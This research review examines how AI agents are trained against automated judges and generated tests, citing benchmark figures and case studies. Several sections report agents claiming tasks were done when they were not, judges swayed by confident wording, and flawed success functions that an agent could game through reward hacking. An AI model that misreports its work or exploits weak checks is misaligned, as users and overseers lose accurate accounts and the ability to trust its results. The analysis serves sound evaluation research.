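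The likely reason is that only the outcome verdict fully benefits from checking being easier than doing. The model judges an outcome by comparing a visible page with a sentence. Judging a single click requires knowing how the website works, because the model has to tell whether the click leads towards the goal. Writing a check in advance requires predicting the address or contents of a page the model has not seen. Judging clicks and writing checks in advance therefore both require much of the knowledge the agent needs to do the task.

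With step-by-step judging, the agent in this experiment also imitated approved steps from attempts that failed overall, so a lenient judge could train it on the early steps of many failed attempts. The comparison used one 2024 model and one benchmark, and a stronger model that could inspect the website first might write better checks.

### How the same judge can be 1.7% and 8.6% wrong

To test the evaluator, the team had people review 200 attempts by each of several models. The evaluator's estimate of a model's success rate differed from the human reviewers' by 1.7% on average, while its verdicts on individual attempts differed from theirs 8.6% of the time. The difference in success rates is smaller because attempts wrongly marked as successes offset those wrongly marked as failures.

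For example, suppose an agent succeeds in 44 of 200 attempts, and the judge makes 10 false positives and 7 false negatives. The judge is wrong on 8.5% of the attempts, but it reports 47 successes, so its estimate of the success rate is off by only 1.5 percentage points. That is accurate enough for comparing most agents. For training, the 47 attempts the judge passed matter more, and 10 of them (21%) are failures.

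### What experts found when they checked the judges

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues tested judges on a wider range of web tasks in *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (2025). Six experts labelled 1,302 attempts by four agents on 351 tasks. When two experts labelled the same attempts, they agreed on 89.3% of them. Of the 12 judges compared with the expert labels, GPT-4o had the highest precision when it received the agent's actions and reasoning along with a text outline of the final page. Its precision was 69.8%, so about 30% of the attempts it passed were failures. Its recall was 83.1%, meaning it passed that share of the successful attempts.

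GPT-4o's errors did not reliably cancel out either. It reported a success rate of 17.5% for the agent based on Llama 3.3, close to the experts' 17.0%. For the agent based on Qwen2.5-VL, it reported 31.7%, while the experts found 22.3%. PAE's error in estimating success rates was small, but it may not be small for other agents and tasks.

The benchmarks' own hand-written programs made the opposite error. They had higher precision (83.8%) but a recall of only 55.9%. One program rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it required the name alone. Programs can also pass failures. Zhou, Yang and colleagues found that about half of their starting agent's passes on two of the original WebArena sites were false. The agent had guessed "no" or "N/A" on tasks that happened to be impossible, and those guesses matched the expected answers. The researchers rewrote the tasks on those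 sites for WebArena Easy.

Newer judges have exceeded 70% precision. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested several on 292 attempts from the same benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 had 89.3% precision but only 54.3% recall, and GPT-5.6 with reasoning had 81.1% precision but only 65.2% recall. These percentages imply that Opus 5.5 passed 56 attempts, of which 6 were failures, and rejected 42 of the 92 successes. Some of the improvement in precision therefore came from stricter judging.

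AUROC, the measure the previous section used for Robometer, is how often a random success scores above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.50. AUROC doesn't depend on how strict a judge is. Opus 5.5 scored 0.933 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.918, so both distinguish successes from failures well. A lower pass mark would accept more of the successes they rejected, but would reduce precision somewhat.

Results for phone tasks are similar. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected human labels for 931 attempts in 68 apps. They tested six judging methods, each with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. People labelling the same attempts agreed 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences. The most accurate judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which reached 90.9% with a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots from the whole attempt.

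Judges that received only the last screenshot and its text outline were right 76% to 84% of the time. Even judges with more evidence sometimes relied too much on the final screen and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. PAE's evaluator could make the same mistake because it receives only the last three screenshots.

Wang, Gu and colleagues also trained an agent with each of four sources of reward. With a hand-written program that was 94.6% accurate, the agent's success rate on a set of easy tasks peaked at 54.6% during training. With a judge that was 92.2% accurate, it peaked at 45.4%, and with two other judges, each 88.8% accurate, it peaked at 42.6% and 39.9%. In this range, a few points of accuracy made a large difference to the agent's success rate.

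### Failures that sound like successes

Lù and colleagues examined GPT-4o's errors as a judge and found that it often accepted the agent's own account. In one task, the agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge, which had no screenshot, agreed. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge passed that attempt too. ZeroGUI, which describes a training system for agents that operate screens, tests a possible remedy, hiding the agent's words from the judge.

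The agent's words don't explain all of the judge's errors. When a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box, the agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped. It told the user only that it had found the product, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", where an agent reports that it has completed a task but a check of the system shows otherwise. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database has no record of one. Advani mainly analysed 9,876 attempts by eight models on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In the airline and shop tasks, almost half of the failures were false successes.

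Advani asked five judges to separate false successes from real ones, using five different prompts. The highest AUROC was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. He also gave three of the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. This raised Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, but made almost no difference to Llama 3.3's. Changing the pass mark would not fix the judges' poor performance, because their scores barely distinguished false successes from real ones.

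Confident language was one of the cues the judges followed. Three of them rated failures with phrases such as "has been processed" as more complete than failures in which the agent admitted it could not help, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is partly reasonable, since an agent that admits failure has almost certainly failed. But confident wording is poor evidence of success when agents use the same phrases whether or not the database has changed.

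The 0.640 came from a test in which Sonnet 4.5 did not see the agent's closing message, so removing the most misleading words helped only a little. Many of the remaining errors may involve changes that are hard to evaluate. Advani identified false successes from the wording of the closing message and the failed check, so these can include cases where the agent made a real change but the wrong one, such as refunding the wrong amount. A judge can catch these cases only by comparing the details of the log with the customer's request and the company's rules.

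The scores are low partly because the test was difficult. Advani left out failures that the agent admitted, which are usually the easiest to recognise, whereas Subramanian's figure of 0.933 covers failures of every kind. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better. But failures that the agent doesn't admit are still an important test for a training system, because admitted ones are unlikely to earn a reward by mistake.

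Advani reports even lower scores, 0.537 at best, on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday app tasks. The judges received only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, without their results, and he found that they treated longer and more complex lists as a sign of completion. The scores are weak evidence about success detection, because every attempt was a failure and AUROC measured whether the judges gave lower ratings to agents that had claimed success than to those that had admitted failure. A judge that correctly failed every attempt with equal confidence would score 0.50. When Edy and colleagues gave a judge clear success conditions for AppWorld tasks, its verdicts agreed well with the official checks.

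The tau2-bench logs did contain useful clues. A simple classifier that counts words and phrases reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. But it had learned from labelled attempts at similar tasks, and those labels depended partly on the same wording the classifier read. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell below 0.70. A system that invents its own tasks would keep producing ones less like the classifier's labelled examples.

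### Which tasks a judge can settle

Precision alone can be a misleading measure of which tasks are easy to check. The table shows the GPT-4o judge's results on four of the benchmarks in AgentRewardBench. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and success rates.

| Benchmark | Attempts that succeeded | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
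| WorkArena (basic office tasks) | 37 of 64 | 95% | 7% | 95% |
| WorkArena++ (several office tasks combined) | 52 of 348 | 56% | 6% | 63% |
| WebArena (general websites) | 119 of 310 | 89% | 24% | 70% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that depend on images) | 79 of 276 | 86% | 20% | 63% |

On the basic office tasks, the judge was accurate on both successes and failures. On the combined tasks, it passed about the same share of failures, but its precision was lower because successes were rarer and it missed almost half of them. A judge has more to confirm in a long task, so a cautious judge may reject attempts that succeeded. On general websites and tasks that depend on images, the judge recognised most successes but also passed a fifth or more of the failures.

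In the phone study, Wang, Gu and colleagues examined 71 false positives, which were failures that at least four of five judging methods passed when they used the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. In 27, the agent had ignored a condition in the task, such as that the car park be the nearest one. In another 27, it had done only part of the job. The final screen can look right in both cases, because it shows a car park or some of the requested changes.

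The premise is therefore most reliable for tasks with a few explicit requirements that the final screens show in full, such as opening a particular forum or putting a named product in a cart. It is less reliable for tasks that ask for the "cheapest" or "nearest" option, have many parts, or involve actions that an agent can claim to have taken but the judge cannot see. More evidence can make these tasks easier to check. For example, a list of all the flights sorted by price makes the cheapest one easy to verify, and a database record can confirm a refund.

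PAE instead limits the tasks to fit the evidence, by telling the proposer to write only tasks that can be judged from three screenshots and an answer. This probably makes its verdicts more reliable than they would be on unrestricted tasks. But users also want agents to get refunds, find the cheapest flights and complete long jobs with many parts, and an agent trained this way gets little practice at such tasks.

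## What goes wrong when the system writes its own tests?

A generated test can check facts that no screenshot shows, but a model has to write it before anyone has attempted the task, so the model must anticipate the different ways an attempt could succeed or fail. Some tests check too little and pass attempts that didn't complete the task. More often, tests written by 2026 models require something the task doesn't and reject good attempts.

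### A world, a reward and a test in one file

In OMNI-EPIC, Claude 3 Opus describes a new task for a simulated robot and then turns the description into a Python program. The program builds the world, moves any moving parts and ends the attempt if, for example, the robot falls over. It also contains a reward function, which returns a score at every step so that the robot gets credit for partial progress, and a success function, which returns only true or false. In Faldor and colleagues' example, "run forward", the reward would depend on speed and natural joint movements, while the success function would only check whether the robot had passed a certain point. The robot practises for two million steps, which takes about an hour, and the success function then determines whether it has learned the task.

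If the program won't run, the system sends the error message back to the model, which gets up to five tries to fix it. No later step checks whether the success function matches the description.

The team had first tried a vision-language model as the detector. It received a snapshot for every second of the attempt, along with the description and the program. After preliminary testing, the team concluded that the models of 2024 were not accurate enough, though they expected this to change. Their test is weak evidence of how well the models could have done, because they published no accuracy figures and their prompt contradicted itself. It told the model, when unsure, both to make an educated guess and to answer that the robot had failed.

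PAE used a vision-language model instead of code to judge success, because an outside program can't read the database of a live website such as Amazon. OMNI-EPIC runs its own simulator, so its code can look up the position of every object and whether any two of them are touching. The OMNI-EPIC paper acknowledges that even in a simulator, a task such as arranging boxes to look like an elephant would be hard to check with code.

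A program that can read the state can be considerably more accurate than a model judge. In *OpenComputer*, tests that read the software's state agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge agreed on 95.

### What 72.7% agreement means

Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people recruited online to watch videos of the robot, read the task descriptions and judge whether the robot had succeeded. The participants earned 25 cents per answer, and each answer took less than a minute. Their judgments agreed with the paper's success functions 72.7% of the time.

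The team doesn't separate false positives from false negatives, so the figure doesn't show which error was more common. Some of the disagreements may also be the participants' mistakes, since a video doesn't always show whether a ball crossed a line.

The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the attempts had passed. In the run the paper presents in most detail, the success functions marked 16 tasks as successes and 6 as failures. Someone who answered "success" every time would have agreed with them on 16 of 22, which is also 72.7%. The videos in the study may have had a different mix of successes and failures, but 72.7% agreement doesn't show that the success functions are much better than answering "success" every time.

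### The Construction Site Cleanup code

Faldor and colleagues published the full program for a task called "Construction Site Cleanup". The site contains five bricks, five metal scraps and five wooden planks, with a bin for each material. Two vehicles move around it. The robot must pick up every piece, put it in the right bin and return to its starting position. The program checks much less than that:

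| The description requires | The program checks |
|---|---|
| The robot picks up each piece | The robot has touched the piece at least once |
| Each piece is in the correct bin | The piece has touched the bin for its material, during or after the robot's first touch |
| The robot carries only one piece at a time | Nothing |
| The robot returns to its starting position | The robot is less than a metre from where it started |

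The bins are solid boxes, so nothing can go inside them. The program also never rechecks a piece after counting it as placed. A robot could push a brick against the side of the brick bin, knock it away again and still get credit for it. If it did this with all 15 pieces and then drove back, it would pass with the site still covered in debris.

In any case, the robot can't do the task as described. It has six actions: do nothing, go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right and jump. According to the proposer's published prompt, the robot can't pick things up and tasks should not require it to. A test that required debris inside the bins would therefore have failed every attempt.

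These flaws are visible in the code, but no agent ever exploited them. The task comes from a run in which the team skipped training and assumed every task had been learned, in order to show more tasks.

The programs for tasks that agents did train on contain similar flaws. In one, the robot must push a cube into a target zone, but the success function measures the distance from the zone to the robot instead of to the cube, so the robot can pass by driving into the zone without the cube. In another, the robot must climb onto a box and jump to the top of a two-metre wall, but it passes if it touches any part of the wall.

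A third program makes the test too strict. The robot has to cross a moving bridge to a platform three metres wide. The success function uses the platform's thickness where it should use its width, so the robot passes only if it is within 25 centimetres of the centre, and would fail if it stood safely a metre away.

All of these programs run without an error message. A person could find the mistakes by reading the code, but a system that invents tasks indefinitely produces more code than people can read.

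### Does a separate success function resist reward hacking?

Faldor and colleagues argue that the success function is less open to reward hacking because it doesn't affect how the agent learns. This is partly right within a single task, where the agent learns only from the reward. For example, many of the reward functions give points for every step the robot survives, so a robot might learn to stand still and collect them. A separate success function would detect that the robot hadn't completed the task.

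A success function can only catch mistakes that it doesn't share with the reward function, and the same model writes both in the same program. In the cleanup task, the success function checks the reward function's record of placed pieces, not where the debris is. The reward function also gives its largest bonus, 100 points, under exactly the condition that the success function tests. An agent that learned to get the bonus by touching pieces against boxes would automatically pass the test.

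The cube task has the same problem. Its reward function uses the same wrong distance as its success function, so the robot earns points for approaching the zone without the cube and more points for staying there. The success function would then count this as a success, even though the robot had not learned to push the cube.

The verdict also affects later tasks, because their training starts from policies that passed earlier ones. In the team's measurements, agents that started from archived policies passed a median of 63.2% of tasks, compared with 36.8% for agents that started from scratch. The generated success functions produced both figures, so neither is a reliable success rate. But the difference suggests that the starting policy matters a great deal, and the success verdicts determine which policies are available. A policy that had learned to drive into a zone without the cube could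 become the starting point for a series of harder pushing tasks. Cube-pushing would also appear on the proposer's list of learned skills.

### Testing the test

Zhou, Levine and colleagues try to catch faulty tests, such as the impossible ones in PAE's experiment, before training starts. The model that writes a task and its test also has to supply examples that the test must judge correctly, in a format called Code-as-Task. In a simulated online shop, the model first looks up a customer's details and orders. It then writes four things:

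- an instruction, such as to return a skateboard and refund a particular PayPal account
- a verification function, which reads the order and checks the returned item and the refund account
- an example solution, which is code that carries out the return
- three failure cases, which are near misses such as returning the wrong item

The system resets the shop's database and runs everything. It keeps the task only if the code works, the example solution passes and all the failure cases fail. Otherwise, it sends the errors back to the model for revision.

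To measure what each filter contributes, the team had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, write tasks for the shop under increasingly strict rules. One author then inspected 50 of the agent's attempts under each rule.

| What a task must satisfy | Tasks that survive | What the inspection found |
|---|---|---|
| The verification function runs | 47.7% | Many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that doesn't exist |
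| The example solution also passes | 9.5% | Far fewer impossible tasks, but more false positives |
| The failure cases also fail | 5.2% | No false positives, but many instructions with missing information |

The example solution shows that the task is possible, at least for someone who knows everything the proposer knows. False positives rise because selection favors lenient verification functions. Suppose 3 of every 100 functions pass almost anything and the other 97 are stricter. The small model often writes faulty solutions, so perhaps only 5 of the 97 strict functions accept their example solutions, while all 3 lenient ones do. Lenient functions then make up 3 of the 8 survivors, despite being only 3% of the drafts. In one real case, the function checked only that an order was marked as having modified items, so an agent could pass by exchanging the wrong item.

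The failure cases remove functions like this. Finding no false positives in 50 attempts is encouraging, although a true rate of a few per cent could easily produce the same result. The failure cases also cover only mistakes that the model proposed. In the paper's own example of a high-quality task, the function checks that the first item on the return is the skateboard, but not that it is the only item, so an agent that also returned the rest of the order could pass.

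The remaining problem is that some instructions leave out information the agent needs. One instruction was to return a thermostat, but it didn't identify the customer. The proposer had already looked up the order number and used it in both the function and the example solution, so the task passed every filter. An agent given only the instruction can't find the order. Zhou, Levine and colleagues count the resulting failures as false negatives, although the verdict is correct in the sense that the agent didn't return the thermostat. The task is at fault, and the agent learns nothing from it.

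### What the filters gained

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 of its own tasks in each of four environments, using the verification functions to judge success. They compared it with the same model trained by PAE's method, with Llama-3.1-8B as both proposer and judge. The table shows success rates on human-written tasks, measured by the benchmarks' own checks.

| Environment | How the generated test works | Before training | PAE's method | Code-as-Task |
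|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Compares the answer with an expected one | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | Compares the answer with an expected one | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Online shop | Reads the database | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | Reads the database | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

The average almost doubled, but nearly nine-tenths of the gain came from the two environments where the test only has to compare answers. In the two customer-service environments, a shop and an airline, the model had to write tests that check a database, and the gains were 4.1 and 1.7 percentage points. These tasks are harder in other ways too, so the tests are only one possible reason for the smaller gains.

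Code-as-Task's advantage over PAE's method may also come from better tasks as well as better verdicts, because its proposer explores the environment before writing a task, while PAE's sees only the starting page or the list of tools. A second experiment helps separate these causes. The team had a larger model attempt both sets of tasks and trained the small model on all the attempts, whatever the verdict. Code-as-Task then led by only 2.1 points on average, compared with 10.6 when the small model learned from its own passed attempts. This suggests that better verdicts account for much of the larger gap, but doesn't prove it, because good demonstrations from a larger model can also make up for badly written tasks.

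Only 5.2% of the small model's shop tasks passed the filters, so it wrote about 19 drafts for each usable task. The surviving tasks also varied less in solution length than the drafts did. When the larger Llama-3.1-70B wrote the tasks, filtering hardly changed this variety. In the calculation environment, an agent trained on generated tasks, even after filtering, did worse on the final test than one trained on the same number of tasks that the researchers had helped to write.

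### How good are generated tests in late 2026?

Llama-3.1-8B is a weak programmer by current standards. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 newer models write tests for 222 tasks from existing benchmarks. The tasks involve calling the right functions with the right values, changing the state of an app or database, or fixing a bug in a large program. Each model received the instruction and access to the environment, but no reference solution. The team then ran the models' tests on a total of 4,993 prepared attempts with known outcomes, including alternative valid solutions, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to fool the test.

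The table shows some of the results. A test that crashed or gave no verdict counts as wrong.

| Model | Valid attempts passed | Invalid attempts rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 0.77 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 0.68 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 0.55 |

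All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid attempts than at accepting valid ones. The difference was largest when the test had to read the state of an app or database. On those tasks, the models' tests passed an average of 27.7% of valid attempts, compared with 79.2% for function calls and 40.2% for bug fixes. This is a serious weakness because reading the state is the main advantage of a generated test over a judge that sees only screenshots.

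Part of the explanation is that a test has to accept solutions its author didn't think of. An agent needs only one solution that works, but a test must separate what the task requires from what one solution happens to do. For example, one banking task asked the agent to submit a credit-card application and record why a customer wanted to close an account. GPT-6 Astra's test rejected any attempt that used a tool not on its list. The list omitted a harmless query that the task permitted, so the test rejected all nine valid attempts. In a shop task, another test used a list of keywords to identify a customer's office items. The list omitted headphones, so the test counted two items instead of three and again rejected every valid attempt.

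Many faulty tests reject everything. Yin and colleagues examined four sets of 222 tests written by GPT-6 Astra, and in each set between 68 and 75 tests rejected every attempt, valid or not. These tests accounted for at least 93% of the rejections of valid attempts. The remaining tests therefore rejected few valid attempts.

A test that rejects everything is easy to find because it also rejects a correct example solution, so the filter that Zhou, Levine and colleagues used would remove it. But the filter requires a correct solution, and the proposer may not be able to write one for a task at the limit of its ability. Filtering this way therefore favours tasks that the model can already do.

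Removing the tests that reject everything also shows that the others are less strict than they seemed, because a test that rejects everything gets a perfect score on invalid attempts and raises the average. If about a third of the tests behind GPT-6 Astra's 94.6% rejected everything, the other two-thirds rejected about 92% of invalid attempts. On a task where the agent succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, those other tests would pass about 7 failures along with nearly all 10 successes. This is only a rough estimate, because real attempts may be easier or harder to judge than the prepared ones.

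### Why the models didn't notice

The models could try out their tests before submitting them. Yin and colleagues examined 16 of GPT-6 Astra's faulty tests to find out why these trials hadn't exposed the errors. They chose these tests because each rejected valid attempts for an identifiable reason, so the sample can't show how common each cause is.

In eight cases, the model had tried the test only on solutions that fitted its mistaken assumption. One test for a bug fix in Django, a framework for building websites, rejected changes to certain source files, although the task allowed them. The model's own trial solution passed because it changed a different file, and the incorrect trial solutions failed, so the test seemed to work. More trials of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. Code-as-Task has this weakness too, because the model that writes the test also writes the example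 solution and the failure cases.

In the other eight cases, none of the model's runs showed its test passing a complete solution. The model could run code in the environment only 20 times per task, and it sometimes used all 20 runs before finishing. In the banking task, it acknowledged that it had not confirmed that a correct solution would pass the test, but submitted the test anyway.

Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high changed its score (the sum of the two percentages in the table) by no more than about a point, but the model used up its allowance far more often. With one harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, it did so on 77 of the 127 state and bug-fix tasks at high effort, compared with 4 at low effort.

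The harness itself mattered more. Claude Opus 4.8 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83 in Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 0.77 in the harness that all 19 models used. But all four GPT models tested in OpenAI's Codex scored lower there than in the shared harness. The reasoning settings sometimes differed too, so these results don't isolate the effect of the harness.

### Telling the model what its test will see

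*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness for writing tests that helps the model in three ways. The first is a list of the evidence the test will receive, such as the agent's messages and the database before and after the attempt. The model must base every check on that evidence, and if the database can settle a question, it takes precedence over the agent's own account. The second is a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and airline service, which cover obligations that a task may leave unstated. The third is a set of nine short principles, such as checking results instead of methods and making each check as loose as possible while still separating right results from wrong ones.

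The rule about evidence deals with agents that claim more than they have done. In one customer-service task, the agent was supposed to verify the customer's identity. A test written without the extra help passed an attempt because a date of birth appeared in the conversation. The test written in Veritas failed the attempt because it found no record of the identity check in the database.

Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven general-purpose harnesses, all running the same model, GLM-5.2. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the generated tests and the benchmarks' official verdicts, with missing verdicts counted as errors. The team first removed tasks and attempts where the official verdict seemed unreliable.

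| Benchmark | Weakest general harness | Best general harness | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | −0.04 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | −0.20 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, by modest margins. The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because the team had developed Veritas on tasks from the other two benchmarks. Some of its rules also came from other τ²-bench tasks and from that benchmark's policy documents. With GPT-5.6 Sol, however, OpenAI's own Codex did better on all three benchmarks where the team could compare them.

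The differences among the general harnesses are at least as informative as Veritas's lead. With the same model and tasks, their kappa on τ²-bench ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. On Terminal-Bench, several scored badly mainly because they often produced no working test.

Veritas's own tests were still too strict, accepting only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. Extra information could make this worse. When the team removed the nine principles but kept the evidence list and the rule library, kappa on τ²-bench fell to 0.25, below the 0.56 the same harness reached with no help. The model had added more requirements, and its tests rejected more correct attempts. A proposer that tries to write thorough tests could easily cause the same problem.

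Official tests accept wrong solutions more often than they reject correct ones. Yin and colleagues excluded 45 of their original 267 tasks because the benchmarks' own tests were defective. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. Agreement with an official test is therefore an imperfect measure of a generated test, which can lose points for correctly rejecting a bad attempt that the official test accepts.

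Both projects used tasks that people had written or checked. A system that invents its own tasks could do better, because it can choose tasks whose outcomes are easy to test, or worse, because its instructions may be vague. Neither project trained an agent on the results of its generated tests, so it is unclear how much improving the tests would improve an agent trained on them.

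## What changes when one model proposes, solves and judges?

When one model sets a task, attempts it and judges the result, its mistakes in the three roles tend to coincide. The same misunderstanding can lead it to produce a wrong answer and then accept it. How much this matters depends largely on whether the judgment uses evidence from outside the model, such as a game's inventory or a program's output.

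### GPT-4 in three roles

In Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent, GPT-4 proposed each task, wrote a program to carry it out, and checked in a separate call whether the program had succeeded. If it hadn't, GPT-4 also suggested a correction. If the program still failed after four rounds of rewriting, the system moved on to another task.

When Wang, Xie and colleagues removed the check, the agent discovered 73% fewer items, a bigger drop than from removing the game's messages or the program's error reports. They explain that the system uses the check to decide when to move on and when to try again. The number of items is a good measure here because wrongly passing a task doesn't add an item to the inventory. But the result shows only that the check was much better than none, and doesn't measure how often it was right.

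The team describes one kind of wrong verdict, a false negative. The check sometimes didn't recognise the string that spiders drop as a sign that a spider had been killed, though the string was almost the only trace of the kill in the game state that GPT-4 received. The proposer also made mistakes, occasionally asking for items that weren't in the game, such as a "copper sword".

Even if the judge also treated copper swords as real items, it would still have to find one in the inventory, where none could appear. The mistake therefore wastes attempts but is unlikely to cause a false pass. Similarly, when GPT-4 tried to make an "acacia axe", the game returned an error, and GPT-4 made a wooden axe instead. In SIMA 2, the agent, task setter and judge also all come from Gemini, but the judge has only video as evidence.

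### Five judges that err together

A mathematics problem has no inventory to look at, so many systems ask the model several times and take a vote. Voting removes errors only if the voters make them on different attempts. Suppose that five judges are each wrong on 20% of attempts and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

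If the five judges always err on the same attempts, their vote is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single judge. The middle row of the table assumes that all five are wrong together on 10% of attempts and that each makes the rest of its errors independently.

| How the five judges err | Majority is wrong | All five are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| Half of each judge's errors shared | 11% | 10% |
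| Always together | 20% | 20% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if votes are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of votes grows. In the middle row, however, adding judges cannot bring the error rate below 10%. Statisticians summarise the effect of correlated errors with an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the middle row ρ is about 0.44, so the five judges are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

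Repeated votes from one model can be close to the bottom row. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that voting over a model's own answers can fail when many of them share a misconception. Asking again can correct an arithmetic slip, which the model is unlikely to repeat each time, but not something the model has learned wrongly.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured how readily models accept their own mistakes. Six models each judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, both their own and those of the other five. Each judgment took place in a fresh context that didn't name the model behind the answer. After adjusting for lenient judges and for mistakes that fool all the models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the judge's own. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 20% of other models' mistakes would accept 37% to 68% of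 its own. Checking in a separate call, as Voyager does, is therefore not enough to make a judge independent.

### When a vote supplies the answer key

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used voting to train a model without any human-written problems or answers. They start with two copies of a small language model. One copy, the challenger, writes mathematics problems. The other, the solver, answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, which counts as correct. The solver then trains on the problem, earning 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

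The challenger's reward is based on 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the solver's answers that match the label, so it is highest when half of them match. The system keeps a problem only if three to seven of the solver's ten answers match. If the solver makes the same mistake all ten times, the system discards the problem, so training neither reinforces nor corrects the mistake. But if the solver makes that mistake five times and gets the right answer four times, the system keeps the problem and training rewards the mistake.

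The challenger therefore learns to write problems that divide the solver's answers, and the vote is less reliable on those problems. Huang and colleagues measured this effect by sampling 200 problems after each of three rounds and treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The other two columns of the table come from a separate analysis, which apparently used Google's Gemini as the reference throughout.

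| Round | Labels right, two models (GPT-4o as reference) | Labels right, two models (separate analysis) | Labels right, one model writes and solves (separate analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 33.8% |

The problems did get harder. The first-round solver, held fixed, scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third. By the third set, only 63% of the labels chosen by voting were right, though voting still beat single answers, since no version of the solver scored above 50.5% on that set.

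The exact levels are uncertain, because the two analyses differ by 14 points in the third round. GPT-4o probably also makes more mistakes on harder problems, which could explain some of the decline. The direction is consistent, however. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives similar figures for VisPlay, which trains a model on its own questions about images. Label accuracy there fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

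Labels were least accurate when a single model wrote and solved the problems. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model's own biases made it overconfident. But the single model also wrote different problems, which may have been harder or more confused. In both versions the solver's own votes serve as the judge, so the comparison suggests a possible benefit from separating the proposer but doesn't test separating the judge.

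Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, use the same kind of vote with four answers per problem. They considered letting the proposer supply the answer, but their proposer and solver share weights, so there is no reason to trust one over the other. One problem in the paper, 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, shows how a repeated error could become the label. The solver worked out that 384 ÷ 104 is about 3.69, dropped the fraction, and answered 235 instead of 235.69. If it does this in most of its four attempts, 235 becomes the label and the model learns to drop fractions.

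Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that nothing inside such a system can correct an error that the model makes consistently. Voting can work well when errors are more scattered. Self-training raised their model's accuracy from 79% to 95% on a separate test of three-digit multiplication.

### Training a solver and a test writer together

For code, tests offer an alternative to voting, because a model can write tests in addition to programs. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes Sol-Ver, which trains Llama-3.1-8B to do both. Each test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should return. The system runs the model's programs against the model's tests, and if at least one program passes every test, it treats that program and the tests as correct. It trains the model to imitate them, then to prefer the passing program to programs that failed,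 and the accepted tests to candidates with other expected outputs. In effect, this rewards the model for writing tests that agree with its own programs.

No outside check stops wrong code from passing the model's own tests, but Lin and colleagues use several methods to make this less likely. The model works out each expected output several times, with written reasoning, and takes a majority vote. The system chooses tests with varied expected outputs, so that a program that always returns "True" can't pass. It also favours sets of tests that run as many branches of the program as possible. These methods catch careless errors, but if the model misreads the problem, its program and its votes can all contain the same mistake.

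Tests improved over three rounds on two benchmarks with known answers:

| Benchmark | Expected outputs that were right | Faulty programs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 42.7% → 51.8% | 12.8% → 9.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 20.1% → 41.5% | 20.8% → 18.6% |

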